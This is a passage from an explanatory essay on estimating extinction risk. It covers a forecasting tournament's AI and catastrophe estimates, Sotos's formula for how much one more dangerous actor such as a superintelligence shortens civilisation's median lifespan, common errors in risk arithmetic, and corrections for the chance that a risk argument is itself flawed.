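There are several reasons to distrust the exact numbers. About 42 per cent of the experts, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated extinction as a priority. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to do so for pandemics and nuclear war, so some of the differences may reflect a general outlook rather than knowledge of a particular danger. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower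 when people gave odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of a percentage. One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to this effect, but nobody had tested them.

The discussion hardly narrowed the gap, and few participants changed their minds. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) offer one explanation in *Why They Disagree*. They used language models to break down arguments about AI from a long-running interview podcast. Optimists and pessimists on extinction disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about present facts. Evidence could settle such disagreements in principle, but much of it will come only from events that haven't happened yet.

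By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts an 8.6 per cent chance, of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Both groups also overestimated how fast green technology would improve.

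The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and individual forecasters did no better than simply extrapolating current trends. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with views on extinction. The results so far give no reason to favour either the experts' 6 per cent or the superforecasters' 1 per cent. More answers are due in 2030.

### Sotos's formula

Sotos uses a formula to argue that a superintelligence would add little to the danger people already pose. Suppose N people or groups can each end civilisation, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year. The chance that none of them does so in a given year is (1 − P)^N, and over y years it is (1 − P)^(Ny). Setting this equal to one half and solving for y gives the median lifespan of civilisation:

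LD50 = ln(0.5) / (N ln(1 − P))

The name comes from medicine, where LD50 is the dose that kills half of those who receive it. With N = 3,000 molecular biologists and P = one in a million, the median lifespan is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same P as the 3,001st actor would shorten that lifespan by 28 days. If 30,000 people already had the ability, one more actor would shorten the median lifespan by less than seven hours.

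The result depends on giving the newcomer the same P as everyone else. Together, the 3,000 biologists have about a 0.3 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, so an extra actor matters little only if its own chance is much smaller than that. A single actor with P = 0.05 would cut the median lifespan from 231 years to about 13. The 2008 survey's figure of 5 per cent, spread over 92 years, is about 1 in 1,800 a year, and even one actor with that chance would cut the median by 36 years rather than 28 days.

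Sotos himself considers an actor with P = 0.05 and calculates that it is equivalent to 50,000 more biologists. He argues that a world with that many capable people is closer and more probable than software that wants to kill everyone. If all 180,000 authors he counts had the ability, the median lifespan would already be under four years, and the extra actor would reduce it only to three.

But the record since then casts doubt on those numbers. If 180,000 people had each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a civilisation-ending plague every year since 2015, the chance of reaching the end of 2026 without one would have been about 14 per cent. Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low for people who know how to do it. At ten in a million, the chance of avoiding such a plague would have been about 1 in 400 million. Either far fewer people have the ability, or those who have it are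 much less inclined to use it.

The formula has two further limits. Sotos introduced it in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), assuming that the actors are independent and that the first attempt always succeeds, so the calculation leaves out reach and lethality. Sotos also counts collapse together with extinction, so 231 years is the median time until either occurs.

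The formula is still useful for comparing threats. If every nuclear war ended civilisation, the 2 per cent annual risk that Barrett and colleagues estimated would be as great as the risk from 20,000 of Sotos's biologists, even though it involves only two arsenals. The number of actors is a poor guide to the danger unless each actor is about equally likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Common errors

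The simplest error is to treat a possible event as a probable one. Szilard's cobalt bomb may be physically possible, but that doesn't justify a probability of 10 per cent, or even 0.1 per cent. The probability depends on whether any government would build a weapon that would also kill its own people.

People also overstate the risk from a machine when they attribute to it all the harm done by weapons it might fire. If malware could fire a nuclear arsenal, its share of the risk would be only the amount by which it made a launch more likely. If the chance of a launch is 1 per cent a year without malware and 1.1 per cent with it, malware adds a tenth of a percentage point, however many warheads it could reach. Listing the full death toll under both "cyberattack" and "nuclear war" and then adding the two would count the same deaths twice.

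Worst cases are useful for finding out whether extinction is possible, but they are misleading when someone combines their death toll with the probability of an ordinary war. For example, someone might assume the largest war, the most soot, no trade and no new sources of food. If each assumption had a 1 in 10 chance of being right and they were independent, all four would hold in only 1 in 10,000 wars. They are probably linked, so the chance is higher, but it is still well below 1 in 10.

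Readers of the RAND study of extinction could make the opposite error and rule out a route because nobody has found a scenario for it. A failed search is evidence against a route only to the extent that the search would have found one if it existed. If someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a workable route exists, and a search had an even chance of finding it, the failure should lower their estimate to about 5 per cent. A small team's search through three methods might justify a smaller reduction.

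### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The second part of the sum is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

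A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many errors never lead to a retraction. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill someone, about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses are wrong. A flaw can be in the theory, in the model that applies it, or in the arithmetic. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric.

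Their main example is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the collider would create a dangerous black hole. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence by itself.

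The same applies to claims that a simple machine can't cause extinction. If someone calculated a one-in-a-million chance that a nuclear war would kill everyone, but there was a 1 in 20 chance that the climate model was badly wrong, and a 1 in 100 chance of extinction if it was, the overall chance would be about 1 in 2,000. A second argument that doesn't depend on the climate model, such as one based on stored food, would reduce the doubt, but it would help much less if it used the same estimate of how long the darkness after the war would last.

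The correction matters mainly for very small estimates and would barely change a risk of 10 per cent. It also doesn't make every tiny risk serious. *Big Bang, Low Bar* considers the objection that, if tiny chances count, people could justify prohibiting almost anything by imagining a terrible enough disaster. But the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed has to be estimated too, and it may be very low. Suppose someone calculates that an ordinary worm has a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone. If the calculation had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and the chance of extinction in that case were 1 in 10 million, the corrected figure would still be only about one in a billion.
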